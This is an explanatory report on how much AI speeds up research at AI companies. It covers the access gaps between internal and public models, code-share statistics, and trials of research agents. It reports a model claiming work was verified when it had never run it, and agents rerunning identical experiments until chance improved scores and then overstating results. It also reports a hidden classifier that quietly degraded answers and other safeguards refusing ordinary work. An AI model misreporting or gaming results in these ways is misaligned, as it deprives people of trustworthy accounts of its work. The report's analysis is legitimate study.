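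The sources are anonymous and give no dates or test scores, so the lead can't be calculated in months. But some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show that the models are very strong at mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of ability in AI research, where a model may have to choose among expensive experiments and can't check its answer with a proof.

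Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it will stop releasing its best models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. Some people favour a compromise in which outsiders can use the strongest models through finished products, for example in science or business, but not directly.

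### Turning months into an advantage

A common measure of progress is task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Suppose that task length doubles every four months. A company whose staff are ahead by a given number of months then has this advantage:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead in months ÷ 4)

A lead of 3.5 months makes the ratio 2^0.875, or about 1.8. If the best public model can handle ten-hour tasks, the internal model can handle tasks of about 18 hours. A one-month lead gives a ratio of only 1.2, and a six-month lead gives 2.8.

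The formula assumes smooth progress, but models improve in steps. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, so its staff may have been further ahead that spring than the formula implies. Just after a company releases its best model, its staff's head start can be close to zero.

A ratio of 1.8 in task length does not mean staff get 1.8 times as much done. Suppose half of a researcher's working time goes on tasks short enough for the public model, and another tenth on tasks that only the internal model can do. If AI did these tasks instantly and perfectly, the researcher would need 50% of the original time with the public model and 40% with the internal one. The researcher would therefore work 1.25 times as fast with the internal model as with the public one.

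Checking the work reduces the advantage further. If checking and correcting the AI's output takes a fifth of the time saved, the totals become 60% and 52%, and the advantage falls to about 1.15. A model that succeeds only half the time may need more checking than that, especially on long tasks where mistakes are hard to find.

The same small difference between the internal and public models gives a larger advantage as AI gets closer to doing all of a researcher's work. If the public model can do the tasks that take up 90% of a researcher's time and the internal model can do 95%, the internal model leaves the researcher half as much to do, so they can work twice as fast. This assumes that the researcher never has to wait for something else, such as computing power.

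### Why the same lag could matter more later

If task length kept doubling every four months, a lead of 3.5 months would always give a ratio of 1.8. If it sped up to doubling every two months, the same lead would give a ratio of 3.4, and with a doubling every month, the ratio would be 11. The access gap can therefore grow even if companies release their models as promptly as before.

*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with forecasts of uplift in software research and development. Uplift is how many times more work people get done with AI than without it. The forecasts come from the AI Futures model, which is from the group behind *AI 2027*.

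| Forecast date | Uplift with the newest internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, staff with the newest model would get 1.4 times as much done as outsiders three months behind. The advantage would grow to about nine times by February 2029 and about 20 times by May. If outsiders were six months behind, it would be almost 190 times in May. The post marks the two lagged figures for June 2028 as guesses.

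None of what the table describes has happened yet. The table assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so it isn't evidence for that speedup. According to 吕, Anthropic judged in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's progress. By the post's own account, the table probably overstates the gap for outside groups working on safety or policy, because AI helps less with that work than with software.

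### Fable 5's limits on AI development

Outsiders can also be at a disadvantage when they have a model on the same day as staff. *Model access for third-parties* lists five causes of an access gap, starting with the one its author considers most serious:

- The company never releases its best model, or offers it only to selected partners.
- It releases the model months after staff start using it.
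- Safeguards block outsiders' requests but not those of staff.
- Outsiders cannot afford to use the model as heavily, or reach a usage limit.
- Staff can train the model further for their own tasks, and outsiders cannot.

Fable 5 is a clear example of the third cause. Like other recent Claude models, it has safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect certain requests and block them or pass them to a weaker model. Most target dangerous work in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Anthropic also added one for requests that could speed up frontier AI development.

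This classifier targets work such as building the systems that prepare data and run pretraining, spreading a training run across many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says the classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to ignore that ban. It also worried about speeding up AI development in general, and companies with weaker safeguards in particular.

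When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, users could not tell whether this safeguard was active. When it was, the model still answered, but less helpfully. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which justified the safeguard by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

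The backlash began within hours. A researcher whose experiment failed could not know whether the idea was bad or Fable 5 had deliberately given poor advice. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the case that companies use safety to justify monopolies. Goldman also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist and feared the limits would slow research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

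Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible. In its apps, Fable 5 now passes a flagged request to a weaker Opus model and tells the user. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have chosen to have flagged requests passed on automatically. Users are no longer misled, but Fable 5 still doesn't answer flagged requests, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

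Fable 5's other safeguards can also interfere with ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in response to the export controls would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. In comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a strategy researcher reported frequent refusals while reviewing documents. Another commenter wrote that Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without the limits on AI research. Evaluators need such a version to test how well the model can do AI research, because otherwise they may measure the weaker Opus model instead.

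The classifier for AI development mainly affects rival developers and outside AI researchers, and it makes almost no difference to a hospital or a bank. It therefore widens the access gap in the kind of work that AI companies hope to automate first.

### Are Anthropic's staff exempt?

The evidence that staff are exempt is strong but indirect. Anthropic says it has the classifier because helping other developers is dangerous, a reason that does not apply to its own researchers. Staff use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. After extensive internal use, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with its own research scientists and engineers, a comparison that would make little sense if the model refused to help them build AI systems.

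Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, criticised the policy and assumed that Anthropic was exempt from it. Goldman reports that he argued Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power.

An accident showed that Anthropic can switch off safeguards for some users. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled the classifiers against biological weapons for about 50,000 outside contractors, according to 吕. The mistake affected about 133 million exchanges, according to both 吕 and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because it was unintentional and concerned biology rather than AI development, it does not settle how the company treats its researchers today.

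A company that worries about spies among its employees, or about a model sabotaging research, could later apply some safeguards to its own staff too. That would narrow the access gap by making the internal model less useful.

### Will the gap grow?

Competition is the main reason to expect the head start to be small. A company that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to a rival that releases a slightly weaker one. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4.

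AI companies also need revenue to pay for computing power. Anthropic's revenue reportedly rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to 吕. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how companies could keep growing that fast without releasing better models. The author replied that they could sell existing models to more customers, make private deals with large businesses or get money from the government. The author gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale.

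Customers' spending gives the author's reply some support. Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of businesses' spending on models, according to the payments company Ramp, because businesses use cheaper models for much of their work. The strongest models are also costly to run. Anthropic's leaked draft described Mythos as "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder, and the company wanted to make it more efficient before general release. A company short of computing power might earn more by selling a cheaper model and using the expensive one for research. But Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale in September, when it already had Model 2.

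Some insiders also think they learn less from early access than outsiders imagine. Buck estimates that working at an AI company is about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and company staff he asked gave similar answers. Employees know little about rival companies' secrets, and many were as surprised as everyone else by the success of ChatGPT. However, Buck is unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider would probably learn more from joining a company. His estimate also covers only information, not the benefit of using a stronger model at work, which matters more to the argument about adoption.

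Governments could make the gap longer. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to some models for testing before broad release. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that government involvement and stronger safeguards will add more delay than competition removes, and that public models will usually trail internal ones by three to six months. The Mythos interval falls at the low end of that range, but it is a single case, and unusual worries about cyberattacks partly explain its length.

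The commercial pressure would weaken if one company pulled far ahead. Buck and Anders expect the information gap to shrink in the near term, but they think it could grow again if AI sped up one company's research enough to give it a secure lead. That company could delay releases without losing many customers. It might also restrict the model to a small group of employees, as a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* suggests, and then most of its researchers would have to wait too.

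## How much of AI companies' code and research work does AI do?

AI now writes most of the new code at several AI companies. Its share of the research is smaller and harder to measure, because much of research is choosing what to try and deciding which results to believe. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and they count different things.

### The published figures

In the table below, the Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the OpenAI figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and the Google figure from Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The last three rows contain an internal target at Meta, an estimate by Microsoft's chief executive and an announcement by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company.

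| Company | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% | Claude's share of lines of merged code |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday in the research organisation |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | More than $600 a day | Model use by the median researcher |
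| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | More than $7,000 a day | Model use by the researcher at the 90th percentile |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | AI's share of new code |
| Meta | Target for mid-2026 | 65% | Engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20% to 30% | Share of code in some of its projects that software wrote |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 80% | Its M2.5 model's share of newly committed code |

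Merged code has entered a company's shared codebase. Committed code has been saved to a project's history, whether or not colleagues have accepted it. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic executives have put AI's share of the company's code at 90% or more, but their estimate also counts scripts and experimental code.

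Google gave its first figure in October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as AleksandarK reported in *AI Contributes to 25% of Google's New Code, CEO Sundar Pichai Confirms*. The share reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. There may be no later figure, because Pichai said in October 2026 that the percentage had lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga (2026) in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

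Semafor compares Meta's target with Google's 75%, but Meta's is easier to reach. If all engineers wrote the same amount of code and the 35% not needed to meet the target used no AI, Meta could reach it with AI involved in only about half of its code. Microsoft's estimate is too old to compare with the rest.

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use AI, not how much code the AI writes. Its unit is the agent-workday, which is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours a person works. That total includes agents running in parallel and the subagents they start. It doesn't mean AI does three days of a researcher's work each day, since an agent may write in ten minutes what takes a person an afternoon, or spend an hour on an approach that fails. Until June 2026, OpenAI's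 agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked.

OpenAI values model use at the prices outside customers pay, so the dollar figures are not its own costs. Over 250 working days, the median researcher's $600 a day comes to $150,000, and the 90th-percentile researcher's $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. The second figure is nearly 12 times the first, so the average of 3.1 agent-workdays probably overstates what a typical researcher uses. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data miss some agent use.

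### How Amodei's forecast turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole. Even Google, which has its own frontier models, had reached only about half by that autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. On average, respondents estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

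The forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true there, and the executives' estimate of 90% or more supports this if scripts count. But Anthropic claimed only "more than 80%" for merged code in May 2026, eight months after the forecast's six-month window ended.

### Who wrote a line of code?

To calculate AI's share of its code, a company has to decide which lines AI wrote. The code editor can record which suggestions a programmer accepts and which characters they type, or a coding agent can label every change it makes. Both methods miss code that someone pastes in from a chat window. They also need a rule for mixed cases. If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, the company could credit the agent with all of the function, half or none. If an agent reformats a file that a person wrote, a simple count of changed lines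 will include the whole file in the agent's share.

The counting method can greatly change the result. In June 2024 Google researchers reported that AI completed half of the characters in the company's code, based on a comparison of accepted suggestions with characters that engineers typed. Four months later Pichai put AI's share of new code at just over a quarter. AI use at Google is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures probably came from different counting methods.

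Anthropic considers its count conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the lines not credited to Claude. People therefore typed less than the remaining 20% of the lines.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may attribute work to AI in different ways, which would make comparisons misleading. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has proposed a common standard for labelling code written by AI. Without such a standard, Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% don't show which company relies more on AI.

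### Why a high share does not mean less human work

AI's share of code can rise because AI writes code that people would otherwise have written, or because it writes code that would not otherwise exist. Anthropic's two figures suggest that the second effect is large. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, and now merges eight times as many. If Claude writes 80% of those 800 lines, 160 remain, which is more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. The engineer would be writing less code by hand than in 2024 only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5% or other software generated much of the rest.

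Some of the extra code is work that engineers had put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, work that Anthropic thinks nobody would have done otherwise. Some of the extra code may just be longer code that does the same thing. Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the number of lines measures quantity, not quality.

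AI's share of the work also depends on whether we count lines of code, code changes, hours or decisions. In a hypothetical week, a researcher tests a new way of filtering training data. An agent writes a long data-processing program, which enters the codebase in four large changes, and the researcher makes six small corrections by hand. The agent runs for 60 hours, some of them overnight, while the researcher works for 40. The researcher makes four of the five decisions that shape the project: which filter to test, how to measure success, whether to believe the answer, and whether to run a larger test. The agent makes the other one, which strange result to check.

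| Unit | Agent | Researcher | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of merged code | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Hours | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Accepted changes | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Decisions | 1 | 4 | 20% |

By OpenAI's measure, this is 1.5 agent-workdays per human workday. If the agent also wrote 3,000 lines of scripts that the researcher deleted on Friday, its share of all code would be 96%. All of these numbers are correct, but a company could give very different impressions by publishing only the first or only the last.

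### What researchers delegate

OpenAI has also published a breakdown of the research work its agents do, using categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database that economists use to study automation. It divides about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad to distinguish kinds of AI research. For example, one task of a computer research scientist is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI replaced such descriptions with more than 60 specific tasks in six phases.

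| Phase | Work |
|---|---|
| Decide | Choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Develop research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Write code and assemble datasets |
| Run | Carry out training and tests, and keep hardware and models working |
| Analyse | Interpret experiments, study models and follow outside research |
| Communicate | Share findings, feedback and decisions |

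OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into these categories, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the output.

Evidence other than token counts also shows growth in technical help from AI. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead.

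The small share of tokens for planning is weaker evidence than it seems that people still direct the research. A decision to cancel a training run takes one sentence, while the code for the run takes thousands of lines, so planning might produce only a tiny fraction of the tokens even if AI made half of OpenAI's planning decisions. The data also come from coding agents, so they could miss a researcher who discusses priorities with an ordinary chatbot. Better evidence is OpenAI's own statement that people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

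People also step in during the work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks from researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Measured by tokens, nearly all of that work would count as the agent's.

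Anthropic similarly says that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person but is much weaker at choosing goals. In an April 2026 project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another over a combined 800 hours of work. People chose the problem and wrote the rules for scoring the results. The project is closer to automated research than anything in OpenAI's averages, but its success was unusually easy to score.

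Epoch AI has tried to rate automation task by task. A task scores 0 if AI adds nothing, 3 if AI does large parts under close direction, 4 if it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and 5 if it completes the task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and it describes them as quite subjective. But they could show progress in planning that a token count would miss.

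### Do the companies exaggerate?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all sell coding tools, so a high figure for AI use by their own staff also advertises those tools. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for business readers, where it argued that better models make more work worth paying for. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, so they are hard to generalise from.

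Employers can also push the numbers up. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. An engineer whose review depends on using AI has a reason to use it even where typing would be quicker. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff joking that the company's AI is bad at coding and makes their jobs harder. Engineers can use a tool heavily without thinking much of it, so the jokes don't disprove the 75% figure. Some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code instead of Google's AI, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code.

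Companies also have some reasons to report low numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Several companies' safety policies also call for stricter precautions once a model can do enough AI research. For example, a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability if it helps as much as giving every researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

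Anthropic's and OpenAI's headline figures are more believable because both companies have also published details that weaken them, such as the warning about lines of code and the rate of human intervention. The trend is more reliable than the exact level, since generous counting could turn 70% into 80% but could hardly account for a rise from the low single digits in little more than a year. How much research AI does is much less certain, because no company has published comparable figures over time for decisions.

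### Better ways to measure automation

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. They cover how much of the work is automated, how that affects AI progress, and how well people can oversee the work.

| Type | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons between people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; reductions in the computing power needed to reach a given score |
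| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions that AI may take without approval |

The survey of high-stakes decisions would address the largest gap in the current data. Whenever a company approved a major training run, the people responsible would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. Companies would also consider the answers highly sensitive because they could reveal strategy.

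Tracking researchers' time would show whether their jobs had changed. Software could sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's output. A shift from coding to directing and checking AI agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would raise privacy concerns, and it would miss thinking done away from the screen.

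Computing's share of research spending is easier to obtain, because companies already keep the accounts:

computing's share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on salaries and everything else, computing's share of its spending is 75%. That share would rise if agents took over work from staff, but also if the company simply trained a larger model, so the paper suggests also breaking down how the company uses its computing power. Growth in the part that runs internal agents, especially relative to the part that serves customers, would be clearer evidence of automation.

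A list of what AI may do without approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run, would also be fairly easy to compile. But it could overstate how much people oversee AI, because a person who must approve each run might approve everything within seconds.

Companies would collect most of these data themselves, so the problem of self-interest would remain. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check some results or run the surveys. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

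Even accurate metrics of how much work AI does could mislead people about when AI progress will speed up. If AI did all of the research except choosing its direction, most of these metrics would already be near their maximum, but progress might still be limited by how quickly people choose. Automating that last step could then greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics.

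## Has heavy use of AI made research at AI companies faster?

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but by much less than their use of it suggests. Use is how much work staff give to AI, such as OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. It differs from output per person, which is how much each researcher gets done, for example in code or experiments, and from the pace of research, which is how quickly that work leads to better models.

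A researcher can run agents all night and throw away everything they produce, which increases AI use without advancing the research. A team can run twice as many experiments and learn little more if the extra ones test weaker ideas. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which may explain part of the increase. The company expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than measures like experiments per person.

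### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded fixes that nobody would have made without Claude. Anthropic found the answer plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

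Such estimates are hard to make because someone who has used AI every day for a year has to imagine doing the same project without it. They may also remember the bug that Claude fixed in minutes better than the afternoon they spent correcting Claude's mistakes. The estimated fourfold gain is also relative to having no AI, so the gain over the previous model must be smaller if that model already helped.

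In a smaller survey, Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it questioned the respondents further, as had happened with the previous model. Respondents said the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, choosing good ideas and checking its work. These answers are compatible with the poll, because a tool can greatly increase a researcher's output without being able to do the job alone.

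### What the companies' records show

Anthropic measured how often its coding agent succeeded by using records of staff sessions, which do not depend on staff's memories. Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly completed the task without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

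Work can still count as a success when it contains a mistake that neither the user nor the judge notices. Anthropic also used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version of Mythos 5 for clear failures. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. It told one user that a rebuilt revenue report was "verified end-to-end", but it had never run the report, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it (Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5).

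Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next in an investigation:

1. Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction.
2. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next.
3. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

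Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At those moments, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

If those two rates held generally, researchers would have to go astray at more than about 68% of such moments for the model to choose better than they did more than half the time. That seems unlikely for skilled staff. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody carried it out. Still, the result suggests that Claude could help a researcher who is stuck.

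At OpenAI, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of various lengths. However, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. An intervention might be a ten-second reply or an hour of debugging, so we can't tell from this figure how much time the agents saved. But researchers often could not leave an agent with such a task and return to a finished result.

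Agents do best when they have a score to improve. Anthropic tests each Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. On the same hardware, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, averaged a speedup of about 4 times, and Mythos 5 reached about 70 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results do not mean that Anthropic trains its own models 70 times as fast.

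The agents that studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one were also scored, in their case on how much of the performance lost through weak supervision they could recover. They recovered 97%, using roughly $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models, so a high score did not guarantee a useful discovery (Anthropic).

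### Has Anthropic's progress accelerated?

Anthropic combined many benchmarks into one measure of capability. By this measure, its models appeared to improve 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading to Mythos Preview as they had before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic concluded that people, not AI, had caused the acceleration. It interviewed the staff responsible for the main advances and found that these employees had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic shared some details with outside reviewers but would not publish them, so the public cannot check this conclusion.

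During the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear how much credit the model deserved. Because Anthropic mainly followed up positive claims, it may have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

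Anthropic also estimated how much a fourfold increase in individual output would speed up progress as a whole. The answer was less than twofold, because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold. A simple formula gives a sense of what this implies:

increase in pace = (increase in output per person)^e

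The exponent e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If a 40-fold increase in output doubles the pace of progress, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold increase makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. This estimate is a rough inference from Anthropic's statements, and the true relationship may not follow such a simple formula. But it shows how researchers could accurately report getting four times as much done while their company's models improved only slightly faster.

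By June 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was accelerating its work meaningfully, but by well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The gains were mainly in engineering, not research judgement. Mythos 5 exceeded the older capability trend by about as much as Mythos Preview had. Anthropic would have expected a larger gap if each model had been speeding up work on the next. It has published only some of the internal measures behind this assessment. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind has also reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not reach the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research.

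### METR's trials with software developers

Randomised trials can measure the effect of AI without relying on people's estimates. METR recruited experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. It then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In the original trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took longer with AI, although the developers had expected them to take less time.

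METR (2026) has since reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

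Both later intervals include zero, so these results alone do not establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and by more than the trial measured, because the trial left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take the developer 20.

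METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers. Timing the work was also difficult, because people often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR is redesigning the study.

The 2025 slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because it came from older tools, and even the second trial began before Mythos Preview existed. The participants were also maintaining open-source software rather than training frontier models. But the original trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, including Anthropic's poll, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI would make them faster or slower.

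### Can agents complete a research project alone?

Several outside groups have tested whether AI can do a whole research project. Before Mythos Preview's limited release, outside testers gave an early version of the model a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. It found four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published an estimate that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the same four. The model had little time for experiments, but it also tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, so it may have been easier than most AI research.

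*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen the paper describing the human method, and they had no internet access.

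Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Under a more generous assessment, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how good and original the results were. Mythos Preview had done much the same inside Anthropic, where it ran about 160 extra experiments on a speed problem, most of them repeats of identical code.

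Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably encountered the human method during training, but neither matched the original result. Astra achieved the highest score of the models by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several poor results. Epoch AI has tried only one research problem so far. The comparison was also demanding, because it used a human paper that had already succeeded, and the many human ideas that fail are rarely published.

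Agents have done better in other tests with a clear measure of success, where they have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. But when Prime Intellect tested newer models on a task with clear feedback and no internet access, none found a fundamentally new method. In that test, the models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results.

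Research without a score is harder to evaluate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from its training data. The agent had computing power, internet access, $3,000 to spend on AI models and six days for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

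The human reviewers rejected both submissions, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed promising ideas, but they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. The AI reviewers they used never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

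The original researchers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues considered ordinary conference review too unreliable, because two NeurIPS committees reviewing the same papers had disagreed on about a quarter of them. The sample is very small, though repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, are known for doubting predictions of explosive AI progress, but they published the reviews and recruited some colleagues who disagreed with them.

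### Ability or friction?

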